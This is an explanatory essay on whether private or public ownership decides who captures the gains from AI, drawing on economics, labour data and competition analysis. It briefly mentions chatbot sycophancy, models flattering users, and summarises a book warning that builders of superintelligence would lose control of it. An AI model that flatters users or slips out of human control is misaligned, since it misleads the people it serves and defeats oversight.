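# Who captures the gains from AI, and whether public or non-profit development would change the outcome

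## The claim that AI's harms come from its owners

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn patterns from vast amounts of text and use them to write, translate, program and answer questions. Private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable ones. People complain that these systems take jobs, use writers' work without payment, consume a lot of electricity, flatter their users, confidently state falsehoods and make a few shareholders very rich.

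Many critics argue that the harms attributed to AI come mainly from who owns it and from those owners' financial incentives, not from the technology itself. If this ownership argument is right, the remedies are taxes, competition law or publicly run laboratories. Otherwise, the harms would continue under new owners, and some of the benefits might be lost.

### From the power loom to the chatbot

Marx made a similar argument about machinery in *Capital Volume One* (1867). He recounted two centuries of attacks on machines, from the ribbon loom that Hamburg's senate ordered burnt in public to the machinery that the Luddites destroyed in the English manufacturing districts. He wrote that workers needed time and experience to distinguish "between machinery and its employment by capital" and to direct their attacks at the second. He argued that machinery in itself shortens the hours of labour but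 lengthens them when capital employs it.

Marx did not think machines were neutral, though. He wrote that some inventors had worked "for the sole purpose of supplying capital with weapons" against strikes. He cited James Nasmyth, the inventor of the steam hammer, who responded to the engineers' strikes of 1851 with self-acting machine tools, cut his adult workforce from 1,500 to 750 and reported a considerable rise in profits. Marx also noticed that his opponents could use the same distinction. If machinery itself does not cause the harm, an economist can call the harm an illusion and accuse anyone who complains of being against machinery. Marx compared this to Bill Sykes, the murderer in *Oliver Twist*, blaming the knife for a cut throat and asking the jury whether they want to abolish knives.

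The best-known modern wording comes from the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who told the journalist Ezra Klein in 2021 that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". He thought people would fear new technology much less if the whole world ran on Denmark's principles, with universal health care, child care for everyone and maybe a basic income, although he granted that not every technology would become benign. But Denmark has private companies and a stock exchange, so his thought experiment changes what happens to people who lose their jobs without changing who owns the technology.

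In 2023 Chiang returned to the theme in a New Yorker essay that compared AI to the management consultancy McKinsey. Executives hire such firms partly to pass on responsibility for layoffs, and Chiang feared that AI would give them the same cover. *The Problem With AI Is the Problem With Capitalism*, published that March in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, applied the argument to illustrators. It argued that where everyone lives by selling their labour, a collapse in the price of a skill causes suffering that the software alone would not.

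In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (Schneier, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders divide AI's problems into two kinds. The technological problems include models' tendency to lack context, mix up facts or fall for stupid tricks. The capitalist problems include who benefits, who pays for the energy, how much the environment suffers and whether publishers lose content and revenue. An AI assistant could give a doctor more time with each patient or let managers fire four doctors in five, and they think market incentives decide which.

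Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, fits badly in either column because it seems to have both a technical mechanism and a commercial reason for being left unfixed. Schneier lists it as a technological problem but blames developers for choosing to train models that please. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Rewiring Democracy Now*, separate the two kinds of problem more sharply. They describe job cuts, careless energy use and the capture of AI's value for shareholders as "business strategies", and offer Apertus, a model from Swiss public institutions, as evidence that AI can exist without them.

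### Three claims that can come apart

People who make the ownership argument usually claim that ownership decides who gets the gains, that the profit motive causes the harms, and that a different owner would act differently. Schneier and Sanders (2026) had the first claim in mind when they warned, in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, that AI companies want to capture the value created by entire industries.

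Any of these claims can be true without the others. A government could tax AI profits heavily and share out the money, and the models might still invent facts. The profit motive could cause a harm that a non-profit would reproduce because it had to compete for the same users. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, write that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic set out to be the alternative to corporate AI and were "co-opted by the same market incentives". They conclude that the state should take the laboratories over if the market abandons them, but a reader could as easily conclude that good intentions and an unusual charter do not protect a developer from competitive pressure.

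Some socialists agree that profit-seeking causes AI's harms but deny that changing the owner would fix them. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) opposes Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to move half the stock of the big AI companies into a public fund. On this view, AI is "not a neutral technology" because investors funded it to make workers' knowledge less valuable, and it will keep doing so no matter who owns the shares. Marx made the same point about strike-breaking machinery, though the people this argument opposes rely on a different point of his.

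### Gains, rent and kinds of owner

"Gains" covers several sums of money, some of which nobody receives as income. Suppose a company sells a tutoring chatbot for $20 a month to a family that would have paid up to $50. The family's consumer surplus, the value it gets beyond what it pays, is $30. The company spends $6 of the $20 on wages and $6 on computing from other firms, and keeps $8 for its shareholders. If investors would have stayed for $3, the other $5 is rent, which is income above what it takes to keep a firm or resource in its present use. Rent often results from market power.

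The labour share is the part of total income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the part that goes to owners of capital. Inside this company, wages make up $6 of the $14 that workers and shareholders receive, a labour share of 43 percent. The figure has usually been higher in whole economies. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) puts it at roughly 70 percent across the developed world in the four decades after 1930 and reports a significant fall since the 1970s. The family's $30 appears in neither share, so a critic can point to a low labour share and a defender of markets to a large consumer surplus, and both can be right about the same product.

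Owners differ in what they can do with a surplus and whom they answer to. Ordinary companies and public benefit corporations can both pay their surplus to shareholders, but the directors of a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, must also weigh a stated public purpose. A non-profit can earn a surplus but cannot distribute it to owners. A public body, such as a state university or a national laboratory, spends public money and answers, at least in principle, to a government. Public AI means AI that public institutions build, fund or run as a public service.

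Non-profit status restricts what an organisation does with its money, while openness concerns what outsiders can do with a model, though people often treat the two as near synonyms. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, but its data and code may be secret; the developer of a fully open model also releases the training data, code and documentation. Two for-profit companies, Google and China's Alibaba, publish open weights. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit, releases its OLMo models with their data and code, yet it depends on Google and Nvidia for computing and, as Sanders and Schneier point out, no public body controls it. Singapore's government programme now builds its models largely on top of Google's and Alibaba's, so it releases models whose original training data it cannot disclose. Open weights limit what any owner, public or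 private, can charge, since customers can run a copy elsewhere, and they prevent the owner from taking the model back.

### The counterfactual test

The counterfactual test is whether a harm would remain if a different kind of owner developed the same technique. Suppose a state university built the tutoring chatbot instead of the company. Parents had three complaints about the company's version.

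The company's tutoring chatbot slipped in advertisements for paid exam courses. A university whose grant covered the costs would have little reason to run them and would probably drop them. The chatbot also praised wrong answers, because the company trained it on pupils' ratings and pupils rate praise highly. A university's chatbot trained on the same ratings would praise wrong answers about as often, though the university might change the method sooner because it would have no subscriptions to protect. The local schools also dismissed their human tutors with their own budgets in mind, and a cheaper chatbot from a university would, if anything, make that decision easier.

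The verdicts depend on what else stays fixed. Without the grant, the university may need advertisers too. With larger school budgets, fewer tutors would be dismissed, and with better unemployment benefits, dismissal would hurt them less, even with the company still in charge. Chiang's Denmark example makes this last kind of change, so it tests the economic system around the developer. Showing that public developers cause the same harm would refute a claim about developers, but would not by itself refute Chiang's claim about that system.

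In 1872, Friedrich Engels tested an early version of this claim. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, by the political theorist Langdon Winner (1986), quotes him asking anarchists to suppose that a revolution had dethroned the capitalists and given the workers the mills. Engels thought authority would remain, because cotton would still have to pass through a sequence of operations, the steam engine would set the hours, and somebody would have to coordinate the work. He called the automatic machinery of a big factory "much more despotic than the small capitalists who employ workers ever have been".

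### Rival explanations

Winner built a general theory on cases like this. He sees "obvious wisdom" in the maxim that the social system matters and the technology does not, but objects that anyone who takes it literally will never examine the technology itself. He argues that some technologies *require* a particular arrangement of power. The atom bomb, for example, needs a rigid chain of command under any government. Other technologies are only *strongly compatible* with a particular arrangement. Advocates of solar energy believed that it suited local democracy but did not guarantee it.

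His most useful case for judging the ownership argument is the mechanical tomato harvester, because researchers at the University of California, a public institution, developed it. Each machine cost more than $50,000, and only large farms could use one profitably. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, while output rose. By the late 1970s, mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Nobody planned this concentration, but it followed from a publicly developed machine, which is evidence against the idea that public development is enough to prevent it. The case is weaker evidence against Marx, since the farms that bought the harvesters were still competing for profit.

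The claim that AI is "strongly compatible" with central control seems easier to defend than the claim that it "requires" such control. Few organisations can raise the money for the largest training runs, but smaller models already run on a laptop. Siddarth and colleagues attribute the pull towards central control to the goal of building autonomous systems that generally surpass people, which they think necessarily centralises decisions. They object to that goal but consider the techniques useful. They estimate that Microsoft invested $1 billion in a single year, through OpenAI, in a language model whose developer had about 150 employees. The ratio of money to staff was roughly the same at Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, in 1975. Gosplan was a public body, so the comparison gives little support to the idea that changing AI's owners would end the concentration of control.

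Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs against AI companies, borrows Winner's vocabulary in *Extinction-level capitalism* (2026). He calls AI "inherently political technology" and expects it to corrode liberal democracy even if it works as intended and nobody misuses it. Citizens have leverage because the economy needs their work. He predicts that if AI replaces that work, AI companies will hand out the necessities of life in return for political loyalty. If a government took the companies' place, people would keep their votes, but they would still depend on a provider that no longer needed their labour.

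A second group of critics cares much less about who controls AI, because they doubt that anyone will. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, direct their warning at "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" that builds superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, with anything like current techniques. They expect the builders to lose control of it by default. Their warning is about the builders' methods and knowledge, so it applies to a ministry or a charity as much as to a company. A supporter of the ownership argument can reply that commercial rivalry drives people to build such systems before they understand them. But a slower public builder would be safe only if it used the extra time to solve the control problem.

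The two camps overlap. Schneier, for example, endorsed the book as "sober but highly readable". But they disagree about policy. Schneier lists a pause in AI research among the popular proposals that miss the social problems behind AI. For someone who fears loss of control, a pause addresses the main problem, whoever owns the laboratories.

Defenders of markets reply that profit-seeking produces AI's gains. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 essay from a free-market think tank, describes markets as a discovery process in which firms try many ideas, most fail, and nobody could have picked the survivors in advance. If government owned the firms, officials would have to make that choice. R Street expects them to favour the well connected and try to influence the models' output, and cites the Trump administration's use of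 its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open. The economist Jeremy Nighohossian writes in *The government has no business in AI* that government "cannot compete with free markets in innovation or development".

The disagreement depends on whether private enterprise outperforms public institutions. In 2023 the technology critic Evgeny Morozov attacked enthusiasm for artificial general intelligence as an ally of neoliberalism, which he said was biased toward believing that private actors outperform public ones. Walter Donway, replying on Econlib, asked who had supplied modern transport, food, medicine and housing if not private enterprise. Schneier and Sanders credit American national laboratories and similar institutions with spaceflight, telecommunications and nuclear power. These examples don't settle much, because they don't show how the other kind of owner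 would have done with the same money and the same problem.

The two sides disagree less about how to divide the gains than their language suggests. R Street rejects public shareholdings but accepts broad-based taxes and generally applicable regulation. Schneier wants companies to pay their energy and environmental costs and to have a legal duty to stakeholders beyond the majority shareholders. He also wants stronger antitrust enforcement and higher taxes on profits, with redistribution. R Street would dispute how far to take several of these measures, but all of them leave the companies privately owned.

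## How the gains are divided among users, workers and shareholders

In the invented example of the tutoring chatbot, the family gained $30 a month, the company's workers earned $6 and its shareholders kept $8. Real figures are harder to find because official statistics hardly measure what users gain from a free or cheap product. Wage and profit figures cover whole economies, where AI is only one of many influences.

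### What users would want for giving up AI

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimated users' gains by asking Americans whether they would give up AI for money. They surveyed 1,491 users in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026 through Prolific, an online panel, with quotas to match the adult population's age, gender and ethnicity. Each person said whether they would accept a single sum, chosen at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500, to go without ChatGPT, Claude and all similar tools for a month, starting the next day.

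A single yes or no reveals little about that person's price, but nearly two thousand answers to random offers trace out a curve. The researchers used a logit model, a standard way of estimating the probability of a yes. The probability that a user accepts an offer of p dollars is

Pr(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β ln p)),

where α and β are the two numbers that make the curve fit the answers best. The median valuation is the offer that half of users would accept. At that offer α + β ln p equals zero, so the median is e^(−α/β), which came to $11.48 in March 2026.

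To calculate the mean, the researchers plotted the share of users who would refuse each sum and measured the area under that curve from zero to $500. A user whose price is $60 refuses every offer below $60, and so counts as $60 in the average. The mean came to $124.50 a month. About 56 percent of the 206 million Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, or 115.3 million people, so the annual consumer surplus is $124.50 × 115.3 million × 12, or $172 billion. The same calculation for July 2025, with a mean of $98 and 98.8 million users, gives $116 billion.

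The survey has continued since then, and Nguyen, one of the researchers, tracks the results on a web page, *What is generative AI worth?*. Nguyen puts the surplus at $183 billion for July 2026. Average valuations fell slightly between March and July, so all of the growth over that period came from additional users. Nguyen also explains that subscription fees don't need to be subtracted from these totals, because someone who gives up a product stops paying for it and should take that saving into account when naming a price.

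### Testing the claim that users get most of the gain

Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that consumers capture most of the welfare gains from these tools. They compare the $172 billion with the $14.2 billion in revenue that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft received from consumers in 2025. If those two sums were the whole gain, users would get 92 percent of it. Collis, a co-author, had earlier calculated a share of about 93 percent for 2024, from a surplus of $97 billion and American revenue of roughly $7 billion.

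The revenue figure is weak. It comes from a forecast that the research company Gartner published in July 2025, halfway through the year in question. It leaves out business customers, which makes the companies' part of the gains look too small. But it also covers the whole world, because the researchers had no reliable figure for the United States alone, and counting all that revenue as gain makes the companies' part look too big, since most of it may go on computing and salaries.

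The question was also hypothetical. Nobody had to hand over their password or received $100, and people often answer differently when the money is real. But even if users had overstated the value threefold, the surplus would still be about $57 billion, four times the forecast revenue, so the conclusion looks sound for ordinary people's use of chatbots at today's prices.

The mean of $124.50 a month is the right figure for calculating a total, but it is a much poorer guide to what a typical user gains. It is about eleven times the median, and half of users would give up every AI tool for a month for about $11 or less. If everyone had valued the tools at the median, the total would be about $16 billion, close to the revenue forecast. A small group accounts for most of the actual total. Of the people who saw the $500 offer, 12 percent refused. Each of them counts as $500 in the average, so they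 contribute about $60 of the $124.50. With seven equally likely offers, only some 270 people saw the largest one, so around 33 refusals account for nearly half of the average, although the fitted curve also draws on everyone else's answers. The $500 cap lowers the average, because some of those who refused would have held out for more.

How often people use AI explains much of the difference in how much they value it. Other things equal, the median valuation was $37 a month higher among regular users than infrequent users, and using AI at work added about $9. Valuations depended little on income.

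A larger sample would also not fix the problem that the offer applied to one person at a time, while everyone else kept their chatbots. A student who demands $200 to give up AI may be thinking of classmates who would get ahead, and that part of the value would disappear if the whole class gave it up together. The same worry applies at work, where nearly half of the respondents used AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not present the total as a full account of welfare. It excludes the companies' own surplus and possible harms such as addiction and lost expertise.

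The survey also misses people who benefit from AI without using a chatbot. The economist Imas's running review of the research, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary breast-cancer screening or to screening with AI that reads the images. Screening with AI detected 338 cancers and required 61,248 readings by radiologists, compared with 262 cancers and 109,692 readings for ordinary screening. The AI was not a language model, but its gains went to patients and a health service.

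### What innovators kept in the past

A large gain for users would fit the history of earlier technologies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2004 estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators kept only around 3 percent of the value of their major advances to society between 1950 and 2000. In a revised version, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), Nordhaus defines Schumpeterian profits as those that firms make when they keep the returns from their own innovations. He derived equations for these profits, estimated them for American non-farm business and for major industries, and again concluded that innovators kept a tiny fraction of that value.

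If innovators captured 3 percent of the gains, they would receive about $5 billion a year while everyone else gained $172 billion. Nordhaus's result is therefore compatible with both a broad gain and a few enormous fortunes.

Nordhaus's estimate does not settle how the gains from AI will be divided. It is an average over half a century in which rivals had time to copy most inventions, and AI companies may find it easier or harder to keep rivals out. It also covers only the innovators' own profits. A bank that replaces clerks with a chatbot it did not invent may profit too, so the other 97 percent of the gains can include those of the bank's shareholders as well as its customers.

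### Two record lows for workers

Two American measures of workers' share of income are at their lowest since records began. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), workers received 53.0 percent of the output of non-farm businesses as pay and benefits in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in a series that starts in 1947. This measure covers about three quarters of the economy, excluding government, non-profits and farms.

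The other measure divides employees' pay and benefits by gross domestic income, which is all the income earned in the country. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that this share was 49.6 percent in the same quarter. That puts 2026 on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half of the country's income.

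Workers' pay can rise even when their share of income falls. In the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose at an annual rate of 2.9 percent and output per hour at 3.6 percent, so the labour cost of each unit of output fell by 0.7 percent. Prices rose by 2.7 percent, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Lower labour costs per unit and higher prices push the labour share down, but hourly pay after inflation still rose by 1.1 percent. Defenders of markets make the same point over a longer period, noting that median household income, adjusted for inflation, was 39 percent higher in 2024 than in 1984.

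Neither measure shows that AI caused the fall, and the timing suggests that AI didn't cause most of it. The labour share was 66.2 percent in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). It was still 63.9 percent in early 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*), so at least seven of the eleven percentage points lost since then had gone years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* lists factory robots, the decline of private-sector unions, and foreign outsourcing, which gives companies more leverage over pay, as commonly suspected causes.

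The speed of the recent fall in employees' part of gross domestic income is the best statistical argument for blaming AI. By Axios's figures, that part fell from 58 percent in 1980 to 51.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025, or about 0.15 points a year. It then fell 1.8 points in a single year. But government statisticians revised the national accounts back to 2021 in September 2026, so the figures at the start and end of that year do not come from quite the same series. The revision also affected the published labour share. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had first published 52.8 percent for the second quarter of 2026, which is below the current record low of 53.0 percent.

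Economists also disagree about whether AI has had enough effect yet to change such large totals. Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the productivity growth behind the falling labour share to a decade of ordinary automation, restrained hiring and capital spending. "Productivity growth protects margins, not income," he writes (quoted in Roytburg, 2026, *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*). Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI's effect on American productivity had become visible, and Jason Furman, who had been sceptical, agreed in March. If they are right, AI has probably contributed to a fall in the labour share, because pay has not kept pace with output.

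AI could also lower labour's share of income without replacing any workers. When companies spend heavily on data centres, their suppliers' profits rise long before any office needs fewer clerks. A falling labour share is therefore not enough to show that AI is replacing workers.

### Output, pay and hiring

Studies that follow individual workers can better show cause and effect, and many find that AI raises output. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software firm that introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents resolved 14 to 15 percent more issues per hour with the assistant. The least experienced agents improved by 30 to 35 percent, while the most skilled hardly improved. Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues (2025) analysed three randomised trials with nearly 5,000 software developers and found that those with an AI assistant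 completed 26 percent more code changes.

The gains from higher output can go to shareholders, customers or workers. Suppose a support agent earns $20 an hour and resolves 2.5 issues in that time, so each issue costs the firm $8 in wages. If the agent resolves 14 percent more, the cost falls to about $7. The firm can keep that dollar as profit, competition can force it to charge customers less, or the agent can bargain for a raise. The agent might also take the gain as an easier day, which would not appear in income statistics.

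In Denmark, the country Ted Chiang offered as a model, chatbots hardly changed workers' pay. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys about chatbot use to official records for 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that AI could affect strongly, and compared how the earnings of users and non-users changed over time. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, they found no effect on earnings, hours or wages, and their margin of error rules out average effects larger than 2 percent. Yet where employers provided chatbots and training, 19 percent of workers said AI saved them more than an hour a day.

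Those Danish workers may have been wrong about saving an hour. When the research organisation METR timed 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks, they took 19 percent longer with the AI tools of early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. The sample was very small and the tools have improved a lot since, but the result is a reason to distrust anyone's estimate of how much time they save. If the Danish workers did save an hour, they either gave it to their employers or spent it on other tasks or breaks.

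Inaki Aldasoro and colleagues (2026) found that European firms that adopted AI paid higher wages per employee and did not cut jobs in the short run. They estimate that adoption raised output per worker by 4 percent. They used data on more than 12,000 European firms from 2019 to 2024 and, because successful companies adopt AI first, matched them with similar American firms to isolate its effect.

The warning signs are in hiring, especially of young people. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) examined monthly records from ADP, an American payroll company, up to September 2025. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 15 to 16 percent relative to less exposed ones, even after allowing for firm-wide shocks. Wages moved much less, and experienced workers kept their jobs. Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger (2025) found a similar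 pattern in the résumés of 62 million workers at 285,000 firms. After a firm adopted generative AI, its junior employment fell compared with other firms, mainly because it hired fewer people rather than dismissing more.

Researchers still dispute whether AI is to blame. Morgan Frank and colleagues (2026) found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Responding to a related doubt, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen said that the link between exposure and falling employment becomes statistically significant in their payroll data only in 2024. Imas thinks the models of 2022 were too weak to affect many jobs, and expects the payroll study to prove right, with the effect starting nearer to 2024. That seems more plausible, but something else would then have to explain the earlier rise in unemployment risk.

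The Danish researchers looked for the same effect on early-career workers and did not find it. Their data end in December 2024, about when the American effect was becoming clear, and the two labour markets differ, so both studies may be right. If they are, an unchanged average wage can hide a loss, because the average excludes people who never get a first job.

Rinehart (2026) similarly argues in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, testimony to a Senate committee, that the workers AI is most likely to replace are not the ones who gain from using it. Two support agents can become more productive while a job applicant finds that the vacancy has gone. An average across all three would hide the applicant's loss.

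Employers report little change so far. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80 percent said AI had affected neither employment nor productivity at their firm in the past three years. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 percent.

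### Profits and the people who own them

American profits are growing quickly. The Bureau of Economic Analysis reports that corporate profits from current production rose by $206 billion in the third quarter of 2026, after a rise of $384 billion in the second, both at annual rates. *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* (Baker, 2026) puts after-tax profits at 12.2 percent of GDP, up from 10.7 percent at the end of 2024 and 5.8 percent in 2000. Baker estimates that if the share were still at its 2000 level, profits would be $2.1 trillion a year lower, or $15,400 per household.

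It is hard to credit AI with all of the increase in profits, because profits also rose sharply outside the computer and information industries. Between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026, they rose by 303 percent in computers and electronic products, which includes the makers of AI chips, and by 270 percent in the information industry. But they also rose by 292 percent in chemicals, largely drugs, and by 590 percent in fossil fuels, whose profits a public takeover of the AI laboratories would not affect. The whole economy grew by 53.5 percent over the same period, before adjusting for inflation.

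Investors expected AI to favour shareholders, and not only those of technology companies. Andrea Eisfeldt and colleagues (2025) estimated how much of each firm's work generative AI could do, and compared the share prices of the most and least exposed firms after ChatGPT's release. An investor who had bought shares in the most exposed firms and bet against the least exposed would have earned 5 percent in two weeks. Share prices reflect expectations, so this does not show that the profits arrived. It does suggest that investors expected many of the gains to go to firms that would use AI in place of labour. A tax or a public fund aimed only at AI developers would miss those gains.

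Wealthy households own most American shares, and many households own none, so Baker's $15,400 per household is a poor guide to who received the money. The family with the tutoring chatbot gets its consumer surplus either way, but it receives some of the profit only if it owns shares, perhaps through a pension. A worker with a large retirement account can lose as an employee and gain as an owner. A 23-year-old who cannot find a first job usually has no such account, so little offsets the loss except cheap access to the chatbot.

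### Gains across borders

Nearly all of these figures describe the United States, and extending them to other countries is difficult even in principle. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured value by how many dollars people would accept to give up a chatbot. Twenty dollars buys far more in Nairobi than in New York, so a Kenyan who finds the chatbot as useful as a New Yorker does would probably accept less. Adding up such answers worldwide would make rich users' gains look larger because those users are rich.

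Profits go to the countries where the owners live, and part of the spending on equipment goes to the countries where it is made. Roytburg reports that American net imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from roughly $50 billion a year through 2023. Buying an imported server raises American investment and imports by the same amount, so it leaves GDP unchanged. The manufacturing income goes abroad, although American chip designers such as Nvidia receive part of the price.

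Access to the tools is also spreading unevenly. Aldasoro and colleagues found that 36 percent of firms in financially developed European countries such as Sweden and the Netherlands used AI, compared with 28 percent in Romania and Bulgaria. The gap by firm size was wider, with 45 percent of large firms using AI and 24 percent of small ones.

In two experiments outside the rich countries, AI had different effects on the gap between stronger and weaker performers. Guillermo Cruces and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 Argentine adults to solve a business problem and gave some of them an AI assistant. The assistant closed about three quarters of the gap in performance between less and more educated people, but most of the gap returned when they later worked without it. Nicholas Otis and colleagues (2023) gave some of 640 Kenyan small-business owners access to a GPT-4-based assistant through WhatsApp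 for five months. On average, it made no detectable difference to revenue or profit. Businesses that had been doing well improved by about 15 percent, while those that had been struggling did 8 to 10 percent worse.

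## Whether competition keeps AI companies from holding on to the gains

American users' large consumer surplus depends on today's prices, and a company without serious rivals could raise them. In the tutoring example, the company needs $15 a month to stay in business and the family would pay up to $50, which leaves $35 to divide. At a price of $20, the company takes $5 of that as rent. If a rival offered an equally good chatbot, the two companies would undercut each other until the price approached $15, and the family would keep almost all of the $35. A sole supplier that knew how much the family valued the chatbot could charge $50 and take the whole $35. Suppliers rarely know that much, so a monopolist usually sets one high price, and families who would have paid $25 go without.

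Firms that use AI in their own products face the same problem, and they can pass it on to their customers. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a country that buys its AI from a foreign monopolist. A fee for each use raises the costs of firms that adopt AI, and so their prices. A flat fee for access discourages new firms, so consumers have fewer products to choose from. If the government caps one fee, the monopolist raises the other. AI also lowers the wages of the workers it displaces, and the fees can stop the goods those workers buy from getting cheaper. The model assumes a monopolist, but lawyers and economists disagree about whether AI tends to produce one.

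### When one supplier is cheaper than two

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it more cheaply than two or more firms could. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, the condition for two firms is

C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2).

Suppose training a model costs $1 billion, answering a query costs a fifth of a cent, and people ask 500 billion queries a year. One company can train the model and answer all the queries for $2 billion. Two companies that each train a model and answer half the queries spend $1.5 billion each, or $3 billion together. The extra $1 billion pays for a second training run that adds nothing if the models are identical.

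Competition between identical models is also unstable. Each company gains by undercutting the other until the price reaches a fifth of a cent, where neither recovers the cost of training. Eventually one leaves the market, and the other can raise its price.

With these costs, the condition holds however large the market gets, because a second company always adds a second training run. But the waste matters less as the market grows. At 5 trillion queries a year, one company would spend $11 billion and two would spend $12 billion. The second company would add 9 percent to the total cost, compared with 50 percent before, and customers might be willing to pay that for a choice.

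### The case for concentration

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman found concentration at most levels of the AI supply chain in 2023. Nvidia had 80 to 95 percent of the market for AI processors. TSMC of Taiwan manufactured them, and Samsung was the only other company able to make the most advanced chips. The machines needed to make those chips cost $150 million to $200 million each, and the Dutch firm ASML was their only supplier.

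In cloud computing, Amazon had more than 30 percent of the market and Microsoft about 20 percent, with Google further behind. Customers find it hard to switch because providers charge them for taking their data elsewhere, and some businesses said that even a 20 percent discount would not justify the disruption. Narechania and Sitaraman expected a few companies to control much of the market for AI models too, because training is expensive and because a company like Google owns everything from the chips to the chatbot. They doubted that freely downloadable models would change this, since running one for millions of people still requires a big cloud provider.

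Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, argue that rising training costs create "a growing force towards natural monopoly". Spending on computing for the leading models had grown about threefold a year. If a market leaves developers $12 billion a year after the cost of answering queries, and a competitive model costs $1 billion to train, the market can support twelve developers. At that rate, the model costs $9 billion two years later, and a market of the same size can support only one. If the market doubles each year, it can still support five. Korinek and Vipra add that the market is growing too, and that nobody knows whether it or training costs will grow faster.

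Korinek and Vipra also consider two feedback loops. In the first, a popular chatbot collects more conversations, its developer trains on them, and the better chatbot attracts more users. They think this loop exists but is not the main source of improvement. In the second, which may matter more, a developer uses its best model to help build the next one, so a small lead grows. Early competition would not rule out either loop, since many digital platforms competed at a loss for years before a few survivors began to earn monopoly rents.

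So far, though, leads have disappeared quickly. In September 2023, when Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had built models that surpassed the original GPT-4, and Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

### Fast followers and temporary leads

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, expect this to continue. They estimate that training GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion, that answering ChatGPT's users cost around $5 billion, and that OpenAI's revenue for 2025 was more than $13 billion. On those rough figures, a second identical company would duplicate the training cost and raise the total cost of serving the market from $6 billion to $7 billion. One company could still serve the market at a lower cost than two, which is the formal condition for a natural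 monopoly, so the figures don't fully support the essay's title. But revenue would exceed the cost of both companies, which suggests that the market can support more than one developer.

They also point out that a factory with high fixed costs eventually reaches capacity, after which a second firm may be able to expand supply just as cheaply. This applies more to data centres than to models, because a company that runs out of chips can rent more and copy its model onto them without retraining it.

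Goldstein and Salib's better argument is about companies that follow the leaders. They cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that better methods halve the cost of training a model of a given quality every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $12.5 million two years later. Followers also benefit because performance rises slowly with computing power. To illustrate, if performance grew with the tenth root of computing power, doubling performance would take 1,024 times as much computing power, and a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would reach 79 percent of the leader's performance.

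Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. OpenAI spent more than $100 million on training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. DeepSeek reported in late 2024 that it had trained V3, a much better model, for just over $5 million. That sum leaves out the research that made such cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge this but reply that anyone can now repeat the result for about $5 million. Both points are right, so the cost of reproducing an existing ability falls quickly even though developing a new one stays expensive.

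A model that performs 79 percent as well as the leading one may be worth much less than 79 percent as much. For example, a programming assistant that makes a mistake in the last step of a long job can be worth very little. If customers mostly want help with tasks that only the newest models can do, a company that is a few months ahead can earn a lot of money.

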